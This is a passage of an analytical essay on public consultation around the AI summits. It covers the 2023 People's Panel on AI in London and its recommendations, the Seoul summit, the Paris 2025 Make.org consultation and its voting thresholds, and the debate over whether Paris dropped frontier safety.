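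The Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser, was the panel's main funder. The Ada Lovelace Institute and two Cambridge University programmes also contributed. An advisory group of ten refined the panel's questions and suggested speakers. Seven came from the organisations funding, running or hosting the exercise, and none came from a government or a frontier AI developer.

### The model from Oregon

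Davies took the idea from the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, which he had heard about on a podcast. Oregon's voters decide directly on some proposed laws, and the proposals can be hard to follow. From 2010, panels of about twenty randomly chosen voters met for several days, with each panel studying one proposal. They heard from the campaigns for and against it and from independent experts, then wrote a page for other voters with the facts and arguments they thought most important. The state printed this page in the official pamphlet it posted to households before the vote.

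The London panel differed from this model in two ways. An Oregon panel studies a single proposal that voters will approve or reject, whereas the London panel had to consider a whole field of policy. Oregon's voters also read the panel's page before they vote, but the London panel presented its conclusions on 3 November, the day after the summit closed and two days after the Bletchley Declaration came out. It could therefore at most influence later decisions.

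Connected by Data (2024) later defended this as a reasonable division of labour. The group acknowledged that a deliberative review may not make members of the public into decision makers, but said it gives policymakers the public's views when people are already paying attention. This aim is more modest than Oregon's, and it depends on policymakers choosing to listen.

### Choosing the members

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs lotteries for panels like this one, sent details of the panel to people who had signed up as potential participants. More than 490 offered to take part. The Foundation drew twelve of them in a stratified lottery, first deciding how many members should have each of several traits and then choosing at random within those limits.

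According to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023), half of the twelve were women and half men. They were aged 22 to 70, came from towns and countryside across England, and roughly matched the ethnic make-up of the UK. The Foundation also balanced the group by experience of AI, from people who could confidently explain how it works to people who had never thought about it. Eleven of the twelve took part in the week.

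The lottery treated entrants fairly, but it couldn't correct for who had entered. Everyone on the list had already shown an interest in taking part in public discussions, and the 490 could also spare most of a working week at short notice. That probably excluded many people with young children or insecure jobs, although a group of this size could still include one or two. The panel had no members from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Davies did not mention political views or attitudes to AI among the traits that the Foundation balanced, so the panel could by chance have been friendlier or more hostile to AI than the country was.

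None of this is unusual for a mini-public, and a lottery among volunteers is still a better way to choose members than asking campaign groups to send someone. One member, Margaret Colling, was a retired librarian who worked in a tearoom, and people like her seldom apply to sit on a government's advisory board. In *Speech at AI UK Conference by member of People's Panel on AI*, Margaret (2024) recalled doubting whether she could still take in new information after years without that kind of challenge.

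### The week in London

The members first met online for two hours on 25 October. Many of their positive examples of AI came from health care. Their worries included social media algorithms, manipulated information, the effect on employment, and whether AI could get into the wrong hands. When the organisers asked them to sum up their feelings in a word, the answers included "curious", "frightened", "potential" and "nervous".

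On Tuesday 31 October the panel members travelled to London and started with AI they already knew, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery. They then went to the British Library for the Fringe, where they heard Nick Clegg of Meta, the journalist Madhumita Murgia, and a discussion of AI safety with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and the MP Chloe Smith. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation joined them for an hour of reflection at the end of the day. The members wanted to know whether AI can have common sense, and what happens in a job interview to the sixth sense people use to read body language. They also learned about model collapse, in which models get worse when developers train them on the output of other models.

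After that first afternoon, Davies (2023) doubted in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI would build trust, because people who learn more about a technology may trust it less.

The members tried out some AI tools on Wednesday. They asked ChatGPT who the prime minister was, and it named Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year earlier. Many were surprised that its training data stopped at a fixed date. At a "Hopes and Fears Lab" run by one of the Cambridge programmes, they talked one to one with scientists who worked on AI or studied its effects. Some came away with lower expectations of medical AI, and one concluded that "the main thing it seems to deliver is time saving". Even so, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023), a facilitator observed that understanding the limits seemed to help members be more hopeful.

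In a Fringe session that afternoon, the members asked the speakers whether everyone should start with what is good for society instead of with the technology. They spent the evening discussing how we want to work and travel, how to deliver better education, whether we need schools at all, and how to deal with climate change. No summit could answer these questions in two days, but the same approach also helped members assess practical uses of AI. In the creative industries, for example, they doubted that faster scriptwriting was worth the loss of jobs and of room for creativity.

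On Thursday they went to talks on the future of work, watched the recording from Bletchley, and questioned four experts on who should do what in governing AI: Katie Arthur from the government's technology department, Martin Tisné of the Luminate foundation's strategic initiatives, Jack Stilgoe of the research programme Responsible AI UK, and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. The last event was a Fringe discussion about democracy. One of the speakers was Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the summit's roundtable on society the day before. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), she had drawn attention at the summit to calls for randomly selected citizens to join AI advisory bodies. The official summary of her roundtable mentions the citizens but not their random selection.

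On Friday morning the members agreed on their recommendations. At half past one they presented them to an audience that included people from techUK, Google, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

### Hopes and red lines

The facilitators, from the company Hopkins Van Mil, asked the members to write a postcard from 2028 describing a world in which AI had turned out well. The postcards described lessons tailored to each pupil, faster cancer research, automated prescriptions, bigger harvests, affordable housing, and more independence for people who have difficulty moving around. One expressed a hope for less screen time. Several included conditions, for example that society should not forget people whose jobs disappear, and that harmful websites should face laws with serious consequences.

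*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) also lists the members' red lines. They said AI should not increase inequality or division, profile people in ways that undermine equality, abuse personal data, replace human contact where that is best for society, or take over critical roles such as those of judges and jurors. These red lines are close to the objections in the Ada Lovelace Institute's review. The panel is small, but its agreement with dozens of earlier studies makes it less likely that these objections were peculiar to its eleven members.

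Members had begun to ask who owns and controls AI, but this remained an open question. One thought that what was good in the public sector could be dangerous in the private sector. Not everyone reached a settled view of AI during the week. After two days, one member was still "on the fence", though with different hopes and concerns than before.

### Seven recommendations beside the summit's agenda

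The panel agreed on seven recommendations, which Davies published the same day in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. The table pairs each one with its closest counterpart at Bletchley.

| The panel's recommendation | Closest item at Bletchley | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments | Cooperation on frontier risks and a network for research | Bletchley created no governing body and gave citizens no role |
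| A British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions | One roundtable's suggestion of seats for citizens on advisory boards | The panel wanted citizens to share in decisions as well as give advice |
| Awareness of AI's risks and opportunities at school, at home and at work | A panel discussion on AI in education | Bletchley discussed teaching with AI, and the panel wanted teaching about AI |
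| A safe transition at work, with training, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into | No session | The programme left out employment |
| A continued national conversation, including keeping the panel going | McLean's remark that officials needed to hear from the public | The panel asked for a lasting arrangement |
| Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs | The objective of using AI for good | The panel wanted to start from needs |
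| Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" | More openness from developers, and tests before release | The recorder would help after something had gone wrong |

The fourth recommendation is probably the most useful for judging the summit. Job losses had come first in the government's own tracker survey in August, and a small group using a different method had now made work one of its few specific demands. A survey respondent who ticks "jobs" might want compensation, a ban or nothing in particular, but the panel members wanted retraining and had an idea of who should pay for it.

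Their seventh recommendation was to give AI models something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which keeps data about each flight and which investigators normally open only after an accident. This would protect a company's intellectual property in ordinary times but let people see openly what had happened when things went wrong. The members left others to decide what a model should record, who may open the record, and what counts as an accident when the harm is, say, a thousand wrongly refused loans rather than a crash. Even so, the idea fills a gap in the agreements at Bletchley, which were mostly about finding dangers before a model's release. It may have come from the comparisons with aviation and nuclear safety that the members had been glad to hear that week.

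The panel and the summit both discussed education, but with a different emphasis. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* describes a session on the "immense opportunities" of AI to transform education. The panel's members hoped for these too, as their postcards show, but they also worried that AI would disrupt learning, and they wanted children to understand and question it from a young age.

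The panel and the summit were closest on international governance. Governments had come to Bletchley to work together on AI, and the panel members wanted them to go further and create a global body that included poorer countries. Similarly, 78% of voters in YouGov's October poll for Control AI supported a global watchdog.

The panel also reviewed the summit and the Fringe in nine short points on a slide. The members were glad that the Bletchley Declaration recognised the importance of safety, that speakers stressed the need for regulation, and that some said not everyone thinks AI is a good idea. They were also pleased with the attention to creative industries, education, jobs and elections. The slide doesn't separate the two events, but some of this praise must be for the Fringe, since the summit had no session on jobs. The members wanted to hear more about climate change, the power of technologists,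 the current harms of social media, and how to involve citizens.

They also wanted more on "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". This complicates the argument that ordinary people care only about present-day harms and that the summit had the wrong subject. The government had chosen this as one of two risks for Bletchley, and the members complained that they had heard too little about what anyone would do about it. The summit had at least agreed on tests of new models meant to address that risk, so it may have been closer to the panel's view than the members realised.

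Other subjects discussed at Bletchley hardly appear in the panel's published conclusions. These include sudden jumps in what models can do, the release of open models that nobody can withdraw, and above all loss of control.

### Who briefed the panel

Surprisingly, neither the seven recommendations nor the nine points mention loss of control. In the August tracker, 34% of respondents named it as a risk to society. If the eleven members had been drawn at random from the population, about four of them should have held that view, and the chance that none did would be about 1%.

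One possible reason is the choice of speakers. The bulletins name these:

- From companies: Nick Clegg (Meta) and Andy Parsons (Adobe).
- From politics, government and international bodies: Chloe Smith, Ed Vaizey, Katie Arthur and Gabriela Ramos (UNESCO).
- From universities, research and journalism: Nigel Shadbolt, Jack Stilgoe, Marietje Schaake, Abigail Gilbert and Madhumita Murgia.
- From foundations and campaign groups: Abeba Birhane (Mozilla Foundation), Martin Tisné (Luminate) and Seyi Akiwowo (Glitch, which works against online abuse).

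The list is varied, and Clegg at least could speak for a company that builds large models. But none of these people was known mainly for work on loss of control, although several specialists in it were in the country for the summit. The list is incomplete, because the members also met scientists and heard other talks at the Fringe, and they saw the recording from Bletchley in which the roundtable chairs reported back. Still, they spent far more time with people who study data, work, democracy and public participation than with specialists in loss of control, and their recommendations are mostly about the last three of those subjects.

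The members could also have considered loss of control and decided that it mattered less, since deliberation is supposed to let people change their minds. With one panel and one set of speakers, nobody can tell whether the members reached a considered judgement or were swayed by the programme. Two panels with different briefings would have been a better test, though the organisers could hardly have arranged that with six weeks to prepare.

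The same doubt applies to the panel's most frequent demand. Four of the seven recommendations deal in some way with who should take part in decisions about AI. Connected by Data, which organised the panel, exists to promote public participation. Its members sat in on the sessions, two of Thursday's four experts were on its advisory group, and the experts were asked which groups should do what in governing AI. Under these conditions, the panel was likely to recommend more public participation. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute had found before the summit that people consistently wanted a say, and Schaake's roundtable of experts and officials independently asked for citizens' involvement. The demand was probably real, but a panel run by a different organiser might have made one recommendation about it instead of four.

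### The evaluation

The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation by Anna Beckett, a researcher who specialises in public engagement. She followed the panel through the week so that the organisers could make adjustments during it, and she collected observers' views in an anonymous survey. On the third day she praised the energy and flexibility of the team and the members, and said the project was "really pushing the boundaries of public deliberation".

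Several of the concerns in the bulletins never reached the final recommendations. Climate change came up on Wednesday and again in Friday's review, but no recommendation mentions it. The recommendations also omit health care, the members' favourite example of a benefit, and the misuse of personal data, one of their red lines. Social media appears only as an example of a risk that people should know about. The members had one morning to turn a week of notes into a list that all of them could support, and a group can agree on broad statements about inclusion and transparency more easily than on specific demands.

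Beckett was not fully independent. The Ada Lovelace Institute had helped to fund the panel and had two staff members on its advisory group. Connected by Data's *Anna Beckett* shows that she later worked for the organiser as an associate. These ties are no reason to dismiss her work, but an evaluation of this kind can show only whether the members felt well treated and understood what they heard, not whether another eleven people would have reached the same conclusions.

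### Replies from the organisers and members

In March 2024, Connected by Data invited the panel's facilitator, three of its members and some of its advisers to discuss the exercise, and they answered several likely objections. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitation, had worried that six weeks of preparation was too little for proper deliberation. She came to think the speed helped, because it created momentum and the intensity of the week built trust within the group. She said she had not abandoned any principles of deliberation and was trying to use what she called "lightning deliberation" in other work.

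Janet, one of the members, responded to the objection that ordinary people can't understand AI by saying that the panel could still ask what value a technology has and whether society wants it. She recalled members waking at three in the morning to write down questions for the next day. Richard Milne, from one of the Cambridge funders, thought the conversation had been about people's lives, on which they are the experts, and hardly about AI. This argument is persuasive for questions such as whether a chatbot should replace a receptionist, but less so for whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Daily life gives little guidance on that question, and the members had to rely on whoever briefed them.

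On the panel's small size, Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued for using surveys alongside deliberation, though she thought deliberation was better for issues that involve trade-offs. Connected by Data said that a review costs only a small part of a large event's budget and suggested that organisers plan for one from the start. A host that did so could solve the panel's biggest practical problem by admitting its members to the event.

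### The comparison with a jury

The members argued for a lasting role themselves, writing under their fifth recommendation that citizens do jury service and so are "already trusted to make life-impacting and significant decisions". This is a good answer to the objection that people without technical training can't follow expert evidence, because juries do this in fraud and murder trials.

The comparison with a jury works less well as an argument for giving a panel power. English courts summon jurors at random from the electoral register and require them to attend, so juries include people who would never have volunteered. The prosecution and the defence each call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. The jury answers a narrow question about one defendant, under a judge's directions on the law. People accept the verdict partly because of these rules. The panel was made up of volunteers,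 heard evidence arranged by a single organiser, and considered a question as broad as the future of AI.

Some of the rules would be easy to copy. In the Oregon reviews, campaigners from both sides present their cases. A panel on AI could similarly hear one expert who thinks loss of control is the most urgent danger and another who thinks it is a distraction, and let them question each other. Compulsory attendance would be much harder to introduce, and few people would want it for a conference.

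### What came of it

Most of the members agreed to stay involved. On 6 December 2023, Janet and another member, Sharif, helped open a techUK conference on digital ethics. Three members later shared their views with more than 40 people from 11 businesses in finance, health care and utilities, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI*. The Fringe's organisers gave the panel a chapter in their report on the week.

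The government's response is harder to find. McLean, who had written at Bletchley that many voices needed to be heard, gave the main speech at the Alan Turing Institute's AI UK conference in March 2024, where Colling also spoke. Helena Hollis of Connected by Data submitted a question about the public's role in decisions on AI, and the audience voted it to the top of the list. Hollis (2024), in *AI UK Conference*, was disappointed with the answer, which was entirely about using AI to analyse what people write in survey text boxes. When the moderator brought up citizens' juries, McLean still talked only about using AI in consultations.

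Hollis had an interest in a different answer, but a journalist's report supports her. In Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*, McLean said that AI would need public participation and that the civil service had to earn people's trust. She also said she knew of no consultation process that would let the public take part meaningfully, though one would be "very interesting". The eleven members of the People's Panel had done something similar four months earlier near the government's offices, and one of their experts was an official from the technology department.

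The panel's main successor was an advisory panel for Public Voices in AI, a research programme that ran from April 2024 to March 2025. This new group had six members, all with experience of earlier public discussions about AI. Some had been on the People's Panel, and the names Margaret, Sharif and Adam appear in both. The two panels are easy to confuse, which matters when someone claims results for either. UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public* uses the first panel's name for the second.

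The second panel does have an effect that outsiders can check. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* credits the panel's advice for the decision to publish the programme's findings as a webtoon, a comic for reading on a screen. Beckett (2025), in *Getting the best from a public advisory panel*, thought the panel had led to real improvements in the programme. But she also reported that the members, who met after much of the design was in place, felt they could have added more if they had helped to design the work from the start.

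In November 2024 the advisory panel met officials from the technology department to comment on early ideas for a new digital centre of government. This is the closest that former members of the People's Panel are known to have come to a policy still being developed. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* describes the meeting but mentions no changes that officials made as a result. The following June, in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), members of the advisory panel were still calling on the government to do something as basic as inform the public about AI, much as the People's Panel had in its third recommendation.

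The organiser has since gained more influence than the members. Jeni Tennison, the head of Connected by Data, chairs an advisory panel on responsible AI that first met in March 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) lists its members as experts from the public sector, industry, universities and civil society, including frontline public workers. The list does not include members of the public without such a role, and nothing links Tennison's appointment to the 2023 panel.

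There is no good evidence that the People's Panel changed a government policy, and Connected by Data lists no such change among its results. The fifth recommendation, for a lasting public role, is the easiest to check. In 2026 the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reported on a new proposal, addressed largely to the Scottish government, for a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly.

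## Seoul and Paris, 2024 to 2025: a mass consultation and a change of agenda

Over the next two summits, the hosts changed the agenda and how they consulted the public. In Seoul in May 2024, governments and companies still talked mainly about the safety of powerful models. For the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts made investment and practical uses of AI central, and 11,661 people took part in an online consultation beforehand.

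### Seoul

Participants in Seoul reached six agreements within a day, according to The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024), but had no means of enforcing them. Only ten countries, most of them Western, and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, far fewer than had signed at Bletchley.

The most practical result of the Seoul summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS found that many of the companies that signed them had published their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. But each company wrote its own framework, which fell short of the independent tests people had wanted before Bletchley.

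Computer Weekly reported after the summit that experts and civil society groups still wanted mandatory commitments and tests of how AI systems affect people and institutions in real situations. They also wanted the public, workers and others affected by AI to take a larger part, though they added that it was "early days yet".

It is unclear whether the public had any say in the Seoul summit. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit that helped run the Paris consultation, said the preparations for Paris involved people more extensively than those for any earlier global AI summit. This suggests that Seoul had no consultation on the same scale, though it may have had smaller ones.

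### How the Paris consultation worked

Make.org, a French company that runs online consultations, organised this one with The Future Society, the university Sciences Po, the French Digital Council and an institute at the École normale supérieure (ENS). The French presidency was a partner, and the sponsors included the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent.

Make.org's report *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) covers a public consultation it ran from 16 September to 4 November 2024. Anyone could answer the question in the title with a short proposal and vote for, against or neutral on other people's proposals. Participants submitted 575 proposals, of which Make.org validated 502, and cast 121,325 votes, or about ten per participant and 240 per validated proposal.

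Make.org's results page lists 649 proposals instead of 575. Make.org doesn't explain the difference, but the numbers of participants and votes are the same in both places, so the extra 74 proposals did not come from a later round. The 649 may include entries that Make.org removed before its analysis. The results are based on the 502 validated proposals, the only ones Make.org analysed.

Make.org sorted the proposals by their votes. A proposal with more than 60% in favour went into a consensus zone, and one with less than 60% in favour and more than 15% against went into a controversy zone. Make.org set aside proposals that more than 60% voted against or on which more than 40% were neutral. It then removed borderline cases by requiring popular proposals to have more than 63% in favour, and controversial ones to have less than 55% in favour and more than 20% against. Finally, it grouped similar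 proposals into 15 popular and 9 controversial ideas.

A participant called Théo, for example, proposed that AI must help to change the lives of homeless people. Of those who voted, 41% agreed, 26% disagreed and 33% were neutral. The proposal had too little support for the consensus zone and enough opposition for the controversy zone. It also met both conditions of the stricter filter, so Make.org listed it as controversial, a category it describes as "both strongly supported and strongly rejected". That description fits the proposal poorly, since supporters outnumbered opponents and a third of voters took no side. Some voters may simply have doubted that AI could do much about homelessness.

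The same category includes a proposal to use AI in hospital management to save money, which 59% opposed and 28% supported, and a proposal to help workers retrain, which 53% supported and 29% opposed. The list of nine controversial ideas alone doesn't show which ones most voters supported.

There were also too few votes to support such fine thresholds. Even if the voters had been a random sample of the population, 240 votes would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, twice the gap between 60% and 63%. The grouped ideas are more reliable than single proposals because each combines the votes on several proposals.

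### The popular and controversial ideas

The table lists all 24 ideas by theme, with the number of proposals behind each.

| Theme | Popular | Controversial |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Train people in the ethical use of AI and its biases (17) | Bring AI into school curricula (21); widen access to AI (10) |
| Governance and democracy | Monitor AI's expansion and define its role (34); harmonise ethics and global governance (20); safeguard democracies (13); strengthen the law (12) | Use AI to guide public policy and democratic processes (19) |
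| Effects on society | Limit AI to specific uses and sectors (27); manage its effects on jobs (8); protect intellectual property and the arts (6) | Make career-change programmes general (14); stop using AI (14) |
| Transparency and trust | Identify AI-generated content (11); secure personal data (8); fund research on bias (7) | None |
| Public interest | Develop AI for medical diagnosis (6); use AI gradually in public services (5) | Ease administrative procedures (56); tackle major social problems (17); streamline administration (14); simplify the justice system (6) |
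| Environment | Limit AI's environmental impact (10); anticipate natural disasters (5) | None |

The popular idea with the most proposals was to monitor AI and define its role, and it had 86% support. It includes preserving human contact and keeping AI under human control to prevent abuses and a possible loss of control. Some participants therefore raised loss of control without prompting, which the People's Panel did not do in its conclusions. But the idea is so broad that it is unclear how many of its 34 proposals were about this risk.

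The proposals to stop using AI were labelled "controversial", but voters favoured one of them by 49% to 39% and another by 44% to 38%. Both had more support than a proposal to simplify all administrative procedures with AI, on which voters split 43% to 43%.

Easier administrative procedures were by far the most common suggestion, but voters preferred a more cautious version, in which public services adopt AI gradually and keep staff who understand what people need. The number of proposals is therefore a poor guide to how many people agreed. Axel Dauchez, the president of Make.org, described a similar pattern at a public meeting on 7 February 2025, recorded in the Conseil national du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne*. He said that participants were fairly favourable to AI in public services, but that most wanted it to help people make decisions, not replace them.

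Voters also liked the idea of anticipating and preventing job losses. They were divided on general programmes to move workers into new careers, although the People's Panel had asked for this kind of training. Proposals for these programmes tended to accept that some jobs would disappear and to present AI as a positive solution, and voters may have objected to that more than to the training.

### Who took part

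Citizens submitted about 90% of the proposals, and civil society groups and academics submitted the rest. Make.org did not give the same breakdown for votes, but it published voters' ages. People aged 55 and over make up 42% of the French population aged 16 and over but cast 53% of the votes. People under 45 also make up 42% but cast only 29%. The gap was widest among those aged 35 to 44, who make up 15% of the population and cast 8% of the votes. Many of them are in the middle of their careers, so the votes may understate concern about work. Men cast 50% of the votes, women 46% and non-binary people 4%.

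It is safer to treat the votes as mainly French, although the organisers later called the consultation global. Make.org compared the participants only with the French population and published no breakdown by country.

Weighting the votes could have corrected for age, but not for interest in the subject. Suppose the country is evenly divided on an idea, and supporters are twice as likely as opponents to take part. Leaving neutral votes aside, two thirds of the votes will be in favour, and the idea will pass both filters as a consensus. For support to reach 86%, supporters would have to be about six times as likely to take part. So self-selection could easily produce 65% support, but it is a less likely explanation for the support of more than 80% for human control, global governance and stronger laws.

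A later French consultation on the same platform, *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?*, drew 33,922 participants from June to October 2025. 85% of votes were in favour of keeping human control and decisions, and 87% were in favour of a better ethical, legal and democratic framework for AI. These participants had also selected themselves, and men cast 57% of the votes. But the age balance was much closer to that of the population than in the earlier consultation, and the main result hardly changed.

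### The experts' consultation

The Future Society ran a parallel consultation of more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. It collected detailed advice on how to put policies into practice. The partners then combined both consultations into five priorities, which they presented at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 9 December 2024. *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, their announcement, sets out what they wanted the summit to deliver:

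- Global governance: an international scientific panel on AI risks, and ways for civil society and poorer countries to take part.
- Shared safety standards: a report card on whether companies keep their promises, and clear thresholds for oversight.
- Education and training for all: a programme on AI and critical thinking, and a task force on disruption in the labour market.
- The environment: a public ranking of models by sustainability, and mandatory efficiency standards.
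- AI for existing public problems: a shared "AI Commons" and a global charter.

At the February meeting, Constance Bommelaer de Leusse of the ENS said that experts and citizens agreed on most aspirations and solutions, and that this showed citizens had good instincts. Her remark treats expert opinion as the standard for judging the public. The two groups did agree on global governance, the environment and teaching people about the risks of AI, all of which citizens strongly supported.

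The match between the public's views and the priorities is weaker elsewhere. The fifth priority, using AI for public problems, was one of the nine ideas that divided the voters, although the partners recommended concentrating on uses with broad support, such as health care and the fight against disinformation. Limiting AI to specific uses and sectors did not become a priority, even though it had more proposals behind it than any other popular idea except monitoring.

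An expert organisation could also have much more influence on the details than a citizen with a single proposal. OpenMined works on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing private data. In *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit*, it credited its own submission with inspiring four of the recommended deliverables: auditing standards, the report card, joint testing by the AI safety institutes and the AI Commons. These may all be good ideas, but three would increase the need for the kind of work OpenMined does.

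### What reached the Paris statement

The participants in Paris set out their shared position in the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The table compares the popular ideas with the statement and with what the hosts announced or presented.

| Popular idea | Closest item in Paris | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and human control | A call for "human-centric" AI | No measure on control |
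| Global ethics and governance | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Taken up, but already agreed at the UN |
| Safeguarding democracies | A promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" | No new measure |
| Stronger laws | References to existing frameworks | Dropped |
| Limits on uses and sectors | Encouragement of AI deployment | Closer to the opposite |
| Managing effects on jobs | A network of observatories on AI and work | Research, but no protection |
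| Intellectual property and the arts | A place in a list of subjects for "global reflection" | Barely taken up |
| Identifying AI-generated content | A promise to continue work on transparency | No mention of labels |
| Security of personal data | None | Dropped |
| Research on bias | A public interest platform that supports audits and openness | Taken up in part |
| Training in ethical use | Education as a subject for the observatories | No programme |
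| Medical diagnosis, public services and natural disasters | A summit theme on public service AI, and examples from health and climate | No commitment in the statement |
| Environmental impact | An observatory on AI's energy use | Taken up, without limits |

The summit did best on the environment. The signatories noted that they had discussed AI and energy for the first time at a summit in the series. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) lists the AI Energy Score Leaderboard, which closely resembles the experts' ranking of models by sustainability, as one of the summit's initiatives. The paper also mentions Current AI, a new foundation similar in purpose to the proposed AI Commons.

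The most surprising omission is that the Paris signatories did not mention privacy or data protection. Misuse of personal data had been the most common personal worry in the ONS survey, and the Bletchley signatories had at least included data protection in a list.

Paris did more on jobs than Bletchley, which had no session on the subject. But participants in the consultation had wanted governments to prevent mass job losses, whereas the signatories wanted to encourage uses of AI that would shape work "positively", and to learn more about the effects. The wider agenda brought the summit closer to people's concerns in its choice of subjects than in what governments were prepared to do.

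There is little evidence that the consultation changed the result. The French foreign ministry's contact groups had started work in the summer, before anyone voted. Make.org promised to send the results to the summit's working groups, so the votes could have had an effect, and the similar leaderboard is a reason not to rule it out. But TEDIC, a digital rights group in Paraguay, reported criticism that the governments had drafted the statement without first consulting civil society or academics. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, thanked the citizens and was glad that they were "calling us to action because it is the aim of the Summit", but most of the ideas with the strongest support called for control and regulation, a rather different kind of action from the summit's.

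### Who refused to sign

China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that hasty legislation could kill AI and urged Europeans to be more optimistic.

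The British complaint about vague governance partly matched the results of the consultation, in which 85% of votes were for harmonising global ethics and governance. The American objections conflicted with two of the most popular kinds of proposal. Neither government is known to have referred to the consultation.

Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* lists Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines among the other countries that had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Paris. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had considered the text vague and unambitious and urged countries not to sign it.

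### The dispute over safety

Bouverot explained the broader agenda to French members of parliament five days before the summit. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she said the aim since Bletchley had been to make the subject more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She said openly that the economic purpose was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years.

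She also argued that training and experiments would reduce people's fears, because those who understand AI better see it as a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks. This may be true of some fears, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's review had already cast doubt on it as a general rule. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, made a stronger case at the meeting on 7 February. She said that people would not adopt a technology that caused fear and division, so governments needed to create room for dialogue. On this view, the economic success France wanted depended on trust.

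Others defended the change of subject. An analysis published by eTrade for all called the summit a success because it had moved the debate from safety towards innovation and the public good. A reasonable argument for this view is that Bletchley had spent most of its time on frontier risk, and by 2025 safety had its own institutes and an international scientific report. The summit series had no comparable institutions for jobs or energy. Many of the countries at Paris also had more reason to worry about getting access to AI than about controlling a model being built by a company in California.

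Critics replied that the need for safety measures had grown. CSIS argued that frontier models had become far more capable since Bletchley, and the risks greater, yet leaders preferred to talk about speeding up progress. None of the companies that had written safety frameworks after Seoul presented them at the summit, and several used the stage to show new products. Euronews (2025) compared the event to a technology fair or a festival, with a DJ at the end of the first day. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objected that the summit had turned to "boosterism" when it should have reckoned with artificial general intelligence.

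The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, a 298-page document with about 100 contributing experts, came out about a week before the summit. Wildeford thought France was "dangerously wrong to dismiss it". Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, spent much of the week discussing it at side events, where loss of control was a common subject. The signatories of the Paris statement asked for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety, so CSIS exaggerated slightly when it wrote that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the signatories made no new commitment on frontier models, and they didn't mention catastrophic risk, weapons or loss of control. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

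Some critics did not want to return to the Bletchley agenda. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, attended as delegates and supported the original aim of a public interest vision for AI. They argued in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that a "false urgency" about an AI arms race was about to push the public's interests aside in favour of the industry's. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, had hoped for an alternative to ever larger models from a few companies, but concluded in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the summit had missed its chance. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported worries about a push towards deregulation, but also a consensus that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI.

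The consultation gives each side some support. Participants cared about jobs, health, art and the environment, so they would probably have found the Bletchley programme too narrow. But they also wanted firm human control, international rules and stronger laws, and the governments in Paris offered little new on these. The hosts could have kept the broad agenda and still set aside a session for testing frontier models.

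After the summit, 44 civil society organisations ranked ten possible measures in a survey by Jeanmaire and colleagues. Each organisation's first choice got ten points, its second nine, and so on. Legally binding "red lines" for high-risk or uncontrollable systems came first, with an average of 7.25, followed by mandatory independent audits with 6.52. A single entry covering sustainability, equity and labour protection, which were closer to the themes of Paris, came ninth with 3.57. Regular summits came last. The Future Society was one of the two organisers. The respondents were research institutes, think tanks and campaign groups that already worked on AI governance, and members of the public might well have placed jobs higher.

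### Students, citizens and researchers around the summit

About 70 students met at the ENS on 10 and 11 February, the days of the summit, to question experts and draft a plan for AI that would serve democracy and the common good. They discussed work, the environment and health care. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, started the assembly with the ENS and Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs citizen debates.

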